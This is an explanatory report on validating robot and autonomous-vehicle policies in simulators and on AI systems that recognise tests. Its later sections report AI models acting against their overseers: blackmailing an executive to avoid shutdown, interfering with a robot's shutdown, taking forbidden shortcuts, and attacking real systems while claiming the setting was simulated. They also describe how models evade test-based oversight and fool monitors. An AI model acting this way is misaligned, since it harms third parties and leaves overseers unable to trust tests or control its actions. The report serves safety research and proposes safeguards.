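WorldEval feeds its video generator signals from inside the policy instead of motor commands. With two other ways of representing the actions, policies with higher real success tended to score lower in the simulation (correlations of −0.86 and −0.33). A model that generates convincing video can therefore rank policies backwards if the video does not follow their actions.

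Li, Zhu and colleagues also present WorldEval as a "safety detector", but the evidence is weak. In their example, a badly trained policy made the real robot throw both arms straight up, and the generated video turned into a mosaic. The mosaic suggests that the policy's signals were unlike the training data, which is useful to know. But a robot can also push a glass off a table with an ordinary movement, and the video might then look normal.

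*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger comparison at Google DeepMind. The team adapted the Veo 2 video generator to predict the views from four robot cameras together. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the whole study included more than 1,600 physical trials. The video model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team reports that the model still makes errors when simulating contact. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

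The team then used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, toys or coloured cloths to the scenes, and rebuilt the edited scenes physically. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that extra toys would matter least and an unfamiliar object to pick up would matter most. The unfamiliar object may have mattered most because the policy reached for more familiar ones. In the videos, for example, it reached for a banana when told to pick up a pink brush.

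*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (Alzayer, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation, an r of 0.982, but it compares a video model with RoboCasa, which is itself a simulator and supplied some of the model's training data. Success rates were consistently higher in the video model than in RoboCasa. In a physical check, the team replayed 20 human demonstrations for each of four tasks. Predicted progress was close to real progress, but again slightly too high. Because the commands came from people, this check did not test whether the model can predict a policy's success rate.

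| Study | Simulation | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Hsu and colleagues | Physics engine | Real robot, 6 policies | 0.924 |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues | Video model | Real robot, 4 policies | 0.942 |
| Choromanski and colleagues | Video model | Real robot, 1 policy in changed scenes | 0.86 |
| Alzayer and colleagues | Video model | Another simulator | 0.982 |

Some recent results are lower. *Token-World* (October 2026) reports a correlation of 0.794 for its model and 0.583 for Ctrl-World, an earlier video world model. Some physical checks are also very small. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used five real runs for each task and policy. If a policy's true success rate is 60%, the rate measured over five pass-or-fail runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking of most policies.

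### A perfect correlation can hide the failure rate

Suppose engineers test three policies and get these results:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real failures per 100 runs | Simulated failures per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 60 | 30 |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40 | 20 |
| C | 80% | 90% | 20 | 10 |

The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, so the simulation ranks the policies correctly. But every policy fails twice as often in reality as in the simulation. A company that required 90% success and relied on the simulation would release policy C, which actually fails one time in five.

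The simulation produces good rankings but is badly *calibrated*, meaning that its success rates do not match the real ones. The rates are too low for DeepMind's video model and too high for Masked Visual Actions, so testers can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount.

Engineers can correct the estimates with physical trials. For these three policies, real success is twice the simulated success minus 100 percentage points. But that line might not apply to a fourth policy, especially one with different training data. A safer method is to run the same policy on the same cases in both settings and measure the difference:

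estimated real success = S + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)

S is the success rate over many simulated cases. In the n cases with a matching physical trial, yᵢ is 1 if the real robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, and ŷᵢ is defined the same way for the simulated robot.

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated cases. In another 50 cases, run both in simulation and on the real robot, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times on the robot. The two results differ in only five cases, which all succeed in simulation and fail on the robot. The correction is therefore −10 percentage points, and the estimated real success rate is 80%. The standard error of this estimate is about 4.3 points, compared with 5.7 for the 50 physical trials alone. Reaching the same precision without simulation would take about 85 physical trials, so the 1,000 simulated cases improve precision about as much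 as 35 more physical trials would.

### Agreement on individual runs

A simulation can match a robot's real success rate and still be wrong about where the robot fails. For example, a robot might break a glass in 20 of 100 real kitchens and in 20 of the 100 simulated copies. If the simulated failures happen in different kitchens from the real ones, the simulation doesn't help identify which kitchens are dangerous.

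WMBench, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues, compares simulated episodes with their real counterparts. It contains 2,989 recordings of real robots doing eight tasks, about half controlled by people and half by a policy. Each simulated episode starts from the first frame of a real one. People score the simulated episode from 0 to 3, giving it at least 2 if the outcome is correct. The remaining point depends on whether the movement and objects look right.

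The project's advertised analysis covers more than 324,000 simulated rollouts, each a short segment of an episode from entries to a public competition. A full episode has about 20 to 30 segments, so there were roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes. That is still a large study, but the number of episodes is the relevant one for counting successes and failures.

Several automatic measures of video quality were misleading. Scores for a stable background had a correlation of −0.45 with the human scores, because a model can keep the background stable by generating a still picture instead of showing the robot move. Scores for keeping objects recognisable throughout the video, however, had a correlation of 0.88.

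The scoring method can also introduce errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) points out that a simple success score doesn't separate the policy's failures from the simulator's. If a cup vanishes from the video, the policy fails because of the simulator's error. The opposite error, in which a failure looks like a success, is more dangerous in a safety test. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*, the conference version of *dWorldEval* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), warns that existing world models can "self-correct" a failed action so that it appears to succeed. *dWorldEval* proposes a world model designed to follow actions more closely.

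### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

A 99% success rate might be impressive for a robot that folds towels, but it is far too low for one that carries boiling water near children. Engineers need many trials to show that a serious failure is rare, even if none of the trials fails.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials with no failures, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At this confidence level, 300 failure-free trials give an upper bound of about 1%, and 3,000 give a bound of about 0.1%.

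The United States has about 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Showing at 95% confidence that a driverless car has a lower rate would take about 250 million miles without a death. Simulation is tempting because a company can simulate that distance much faster than its cars can drive it, and can do so again after every software update.

But the 3/n rule only limits the failure rate in simulation. Suppose the simulation shows a quarter of real failures as failures, roughly the fraction for one version of DreamDojo in MiraBench. Then 3,000 clean simulated runs are compatible with a real failure rate of up to 0.4%, not 0.1%. Engineers would also need examples of real failures to measure this fraction, which they lack when failures are rare. If the simulation never shows a certain kind of failure, even a billion runs provide no evidence about how often it really happens.

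The trials must also be independent. Running each of 80 scenes a thousand times gives 80,000 runs, but if the result depends mainly on the scene, there are effectively only 80 trials. That is too few to rule out failures in almost 4% of new scenes.

An automatic judge can make more errors than the policy has failures. Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to score videos, and it gave the same score as people for 87.8% of them. Suppose a better judge is right 95% of the time, for successes and failures alike, and a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 runs. The judge will flag about 59 runs as failures, but only 9 or 10 of them will be real. People can review the flagged runs, but they won't see the failures the judge missed unless they also check a sample of the apparent successes.

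### Searching for failures

Engineers can save a great deal of time by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation than they are in life. To estimate the real failure rate, they then give each simulated failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of situation xᵢ is p in real use and q in the test. This method is called *importance sampling*.

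Suppose an obstacle falls in front of a car on 1 trip in 10,000. Engineers run 1,000 simulated trips and include the obstacle in half of them, so each of those 500 trips has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the car crashes in 50 of them, the estimated rate of these crashes is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or 1 in 100,000 trips. If the obstacle appeared at its real rate, the engineers would need about 5 million simulated trips to see 50 such crashes.

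The estimate depends on how well the engineers know p. If obstacles really fall on 1 trip in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate also covers only the danger the engineers chose to look for. The other 500 trips had no obstacles and no crashes, but by the 3/n rule they can only rule out a crash rate above 0.6% on ordinary trips. That limit is 600 times the estimated rate of obstacle crashes, so a search for one danger cannot replace broad testing.

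A search can find faults to fix even when nobody knows how common a situation is. Choromanski and colleagues used a language model to select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, then ran their policy on them in the video model. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on the keyboard. The team recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

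This is some of the best evidence for simulated safety tests, because the simulation found dangerous behaviour before anyone risked injury. But the examples don't show how often a predicted danger is real, or how many dangers the search missed. An automated search can also find flaws in the simulator instead of the policy, for the same reason that planners exploit them. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time but does less harm than a missed danger, so simulation is better suited to finding failures than to proving that there are none.

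### The Waymo World Model

The most prominent example outside the laboratory is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (*The Waymo World Model*, 2026). By then its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and its software had driven billions of miles in simulation.

The model generates camera images together with lidar data, the distance measurements that Waymo's cars make with lasers. Genie 3 learned from ordinary video, so Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar in the format of its own sensors. Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

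- **Driving actions** let them replay a recorded trip with a different decision. They can test whether the car could safely have gone ahead at a point where it actually gave way.
- **Scene layouts** let them change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- **Written instructions** change the weather or the time of day, or create a whole new scene.

The model can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. A more efficient version can run longer scenes, such as two cars negotiating a narrow street.

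Waymo uses the model to prepare its software for things its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded street, a vehicle driving the wrong way or an elephant. A scene reconstructed from recordings breaks down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras did not record what was there. The generative model can fill in the missing parts, so it is much more useful for testing what would have happened if the car had driven differently.

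The missing parts are also the hardest to check. Waymo can compare a simulation of a recorded trip with the recording, but it has no recording of what would have happened if the car hadn't given way. Checking what lidar measures inside a tornado would be harder still. Waymo's announcement calls the results highly realistic and shows many videos, but it gives no figures for how closely simulated sensor data, driving decisions or crash rates match real ones. The announcement is good evidence that a major operator finds the technology useful, but it does not show how much a clean record in simulation should count towards a decision to deploy.

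To estimate a crash rate from a wide range of simulated strange events, Waymo would need to know how often each event happens and weight the results accordingly. A simulated elephant on the road might still reveal a fault in how the software handles large unfamiliar animals, even if no Waymo car ever meets a real one.

### What regulators accept

On 24 June 2026, UNECE, the United Nations body behind many international vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes two sets of rules. One is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including EU members and Japan.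 The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also involves countries outside that system, such as the United States and China. These countries still have to put it into national law.

Under the rules, simulation is one kind of evidence among several. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, have their safety management audited, and monitor their vehicles after release, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). UN News (2026) adds that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft, says that validation combines simulation with tests on tracks and real roads. According to the analysis, the rules rely on this overall case for safety instead of explicit performance targets, so no fixed number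 of simulated miles is enough to earn approval.

*Credibility* here applies to the whole toolchain, including the vehicle model, the sensor models, the scenarios and the people who use them. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, set out the idea in detail. It asks about five properties of a simulation:

- **Capability:** what it can model, and what risks come with its limits.
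- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces real data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the system under test and the conditions in which that system will drive.

The last property prevents a manufacturer from reusing a good result where it doesn't apply. A simulator that predicts braking distances accurately on dry roads may be credible for a desert city but not for a city with icy winters. Accuracy is likely to be the hardest property to demonstrate for learned simulators. A manufacturer can compare a generated rainstorm with recordings of real rain, but it may have no recordings to compare with a generated tornado.

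Much still depends on how authorities apply the criteria. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance that covers frameworks for assessing the credibility of simulations. UNECE's working group planned to refine the draft for its September 2026 session. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, says the new rules are the beginning of an evolving framework and should not be taken as definitive validation of the technology.

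There is no equally detailed procedure for judging simulators used to test robots. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of their machines and an outside body to assess certain safety functions based on machine learning, but it doesn't include a comparable one. The maker of a household robot can use simulated tests in its risk assessment, but has to decide for itself how closely the simulated kitchen must match a real one.

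## Do AI systems act the same in simulation as in reality?

Even a simulated kitchen with accurate physics can give misleading results if the AI system controlling the robot recognises it as a test and acts differently. Mistaking a real kitchen for a simulated one is more dangerous, because the system may then act as if its errors could hurt nobody.

Both problems arise mainly in systems that can reason about their setting. A small policy that only turns camera images into motor commands may also behave differently in simulation, but the cause is usually the sim-to-real gap. A language model that plans a robot's tasks can reason about whether the scene is a test. Most of the evidence so far comes from language models that write code or run commands on computers, not from robots.

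### How well do language models recognise tests?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether someone needed the answer or only wanted to see how the model would respond. Each record's score was the share of replies that pointed to a test.

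Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 12 models, rates a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random record of real use about 89% of the time. The two weakest models do so about 76% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, so later models may do better still.

Because the team asked the models directly, these figures are best read as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly. The figures don't show whether a model acts on what it notices. Writing style also affects the scores. For real conversations, about 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had taken part.

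Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6, can also recognise tests (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

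For Anthropic's November 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly each test transcript showed the model treating the situation as a test. This recognition was connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic didn't report how much the choices changed, or in which direction. This gap is serious because recognising a test could make a model either more careful or more reckless. In its June report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic had described the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

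### Does recognition change behaviour?

AI systems can act differently when they recognise, or are told, that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and decrypted the answers. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% of attempts to 7%, but hardly affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a few days' work on one task.

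Similarly, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour. A safety test could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the other direction. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles, and all six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but naming the test's correct objective and naming a wrong one shifted success substantially in opposite directions. By analogy, a robot's planner that treats a simulated test as a test of speed might ignore a wet-floor sign that it would heed in a real kitchen.

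### What a model's statements can show

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) compared how Claude Opus 4 behaved when it said a scenario was real and when it said it was a test. The model read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the scenario was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

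These figures show that the model's statement predicted its behaviour well in this scenario, but not that the belief caused the behaviour, because the model sorted the runs itself. Whatever led it to call one run a test might also have made it more cautious, or it might have settled on an action and then described the scenario to fit. Changing the evidence and observing the effect, as peralice did, is a better test of cause.

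Models that say they are being tested don't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so silence is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed.

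### Mistaking a real setting for a simulated one

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner had left the test environment online, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. A later assessment by Anthropic describes what each of the four models involved wrote about its setting:

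- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it took harmful actions against real systems.
- An internal research model concluded that it was in a replica of the internet and broke into real systems, but stopped when it recognised a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated outside systems as part of the exercise after it had tried and failed to end an impossible task.

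Anthropic first explained the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed their targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation because the only support for it was what the models had written. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

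The team also reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the setting was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, much as before. A mistaken belief that the setting was simulated therefore explains little of what it did. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no single cause in the model's training.

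The evidence on robots is much more limited. In 2026, Palisade Research put a language model in control of a robot dog and found that the model sometimes interfered with its own shutdown, both in simulation and on the physical robot. Palisade ran too few physical trials to show whether the rate of interference differed between the two. Google DeepMind's robot policy also behaved in the same unsafe ways in simulation and in reality, but the team compared its behavior only in scenes chosen for their hazards.

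### Keeping simulated and real commands apart

Robot software often sends the same commands to a simulated arm as to a real one, so developers can switch between them without rewriting the program. But if both arms receive commands on the same network under the same name, a command meant for the simulated arm could move the real one.

A safer design uses separate channels for simulated and real commands. The simulator has no connection to the motors, and only a small program, the *gateway*, can send them commands. A planner can then safely swing the simulated arm at any speed. But separation doesn't help if the planner uses the real channel and treats it as simulated, so the robot needs other safeguards too.

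A **physical enable switch** cuts power to a robot's motors whether the software classifies its environment as simulated or real. On many industrial robots, the arm moves only while a person holds the switch in its middle position. It stops if they let go or squeeze hard in alarm. The need for someone to hold the switch limits its use for a household robot.

In a **commit step**, the gateway pauses between planning and execution. It notifies the planner that the next command will move a real machine, lists what the machine may touch, and requests confirmation. The confirmation should expire quickly, because a person may walk into the scene.

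Anthropic's reruns indirectly support such a step. When told plainly that the target was a live system on the public internet, Mythos 5 never carried out its original plan, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of reruns when given immediately before the action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier. A robot should therefore get the notice before each risky action rather than once at the start of the day.

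The notice also has to say what the robot is allowed to do. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, and more evidence of this made no difference. It acted against the target in 69% of unmodified reruns, in 23% when a banner said that access was not permitted, and in none when the operator explicitly prohibited it.

The planner should also have a working way to give up, so that a robot asked to fetch a missing jug can report the jug missing instead of searching a neighbour's kitchen. Anthropic's team changed the internal research model's instructions to let it end an impossible task with a command, without penalty. In one set of reruns, the model always gave up within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. In reruns that started later, when it was already reasoning about whether its setting was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

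Logs should mark every action as simulated or real, and the label should come from the gateway, not from the planner's description. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. When the team removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

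**Staged physical trials** can then show whether behaviour changes as the consequences become real:

1. The robot receives live camera images with its motors switched off, and the gateway records the commands it would have carried out.
2. The robot moves slowly behind a fence and handles soft or unbreakable objects.
3. It works at normal speed while a person holds the enable switch.
4. It works without the switch, but the limits on speed and force remain.

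At each stage, engineers can compare the robot's speed, refusals and responses to warnings with those in simulation. A few dozen trials can't rule out rare failures, but they could reveal a large change in behaviour. In the first stage, a language model may detect that nothing moves and infer that it is in a test, which would make the comparison less reliable.

### The limits of realism

The obvious way to stop models from recognising tests is to make the tests more realistic. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method in which a new model continues real conversations that have had identifying details removed. This is harder with a robot because, as with Waymo's recorded trips, a recording doesn't show what would have happened if the machine had moved differently.

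Small flaws can also reveal that a setting is simulated. Anthropic re-created the Mythos 5 incident in simulation and notes that the messages supposedly from people, which a language model wrote, can read that way. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that the setting was simulated. Since they were right, the test can't show whether they would do the same in a real setting.

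More realistic simulations may make it harder for a system to recognise when it is in the real world. Suppose 90 of every 100 kitchens a system encounters are simulated, and realistic reflections appear in all the real kitchens but only 10% of the simulated ones. A kitchen with such reflections has about a 53% chance of being real. If better graphics put such reflections in 80% of the simulated kitchens, that chance falls to about 12%.

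*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real settings look more like tests, so that a model planning to misbehave only when unobserved could never be sure it was unobserved. This might restrain a model that behaves well in tests to hide its aims. But it could be dangerous with a model like Mythos 5, which justified harmful actions on the grounds that it was in a simulation. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic instead asks the model to "behave as if the consequences may be real", whether or not it suspects a test. This would address both problems if models did it reliably.

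The commit step creates a similar conflict. If the notice about a real machine appears only outside simulation, the planner can infer from its absence that it is in a test. If engineers also include the notice in simulated runs, it is false there, and the planner may learn to ignore it. Engineers can avoid this conflict by testing the commit step on a physical robot with an unbreakable jug and nobody within reach, where the notice is true and a mistake does little harm.
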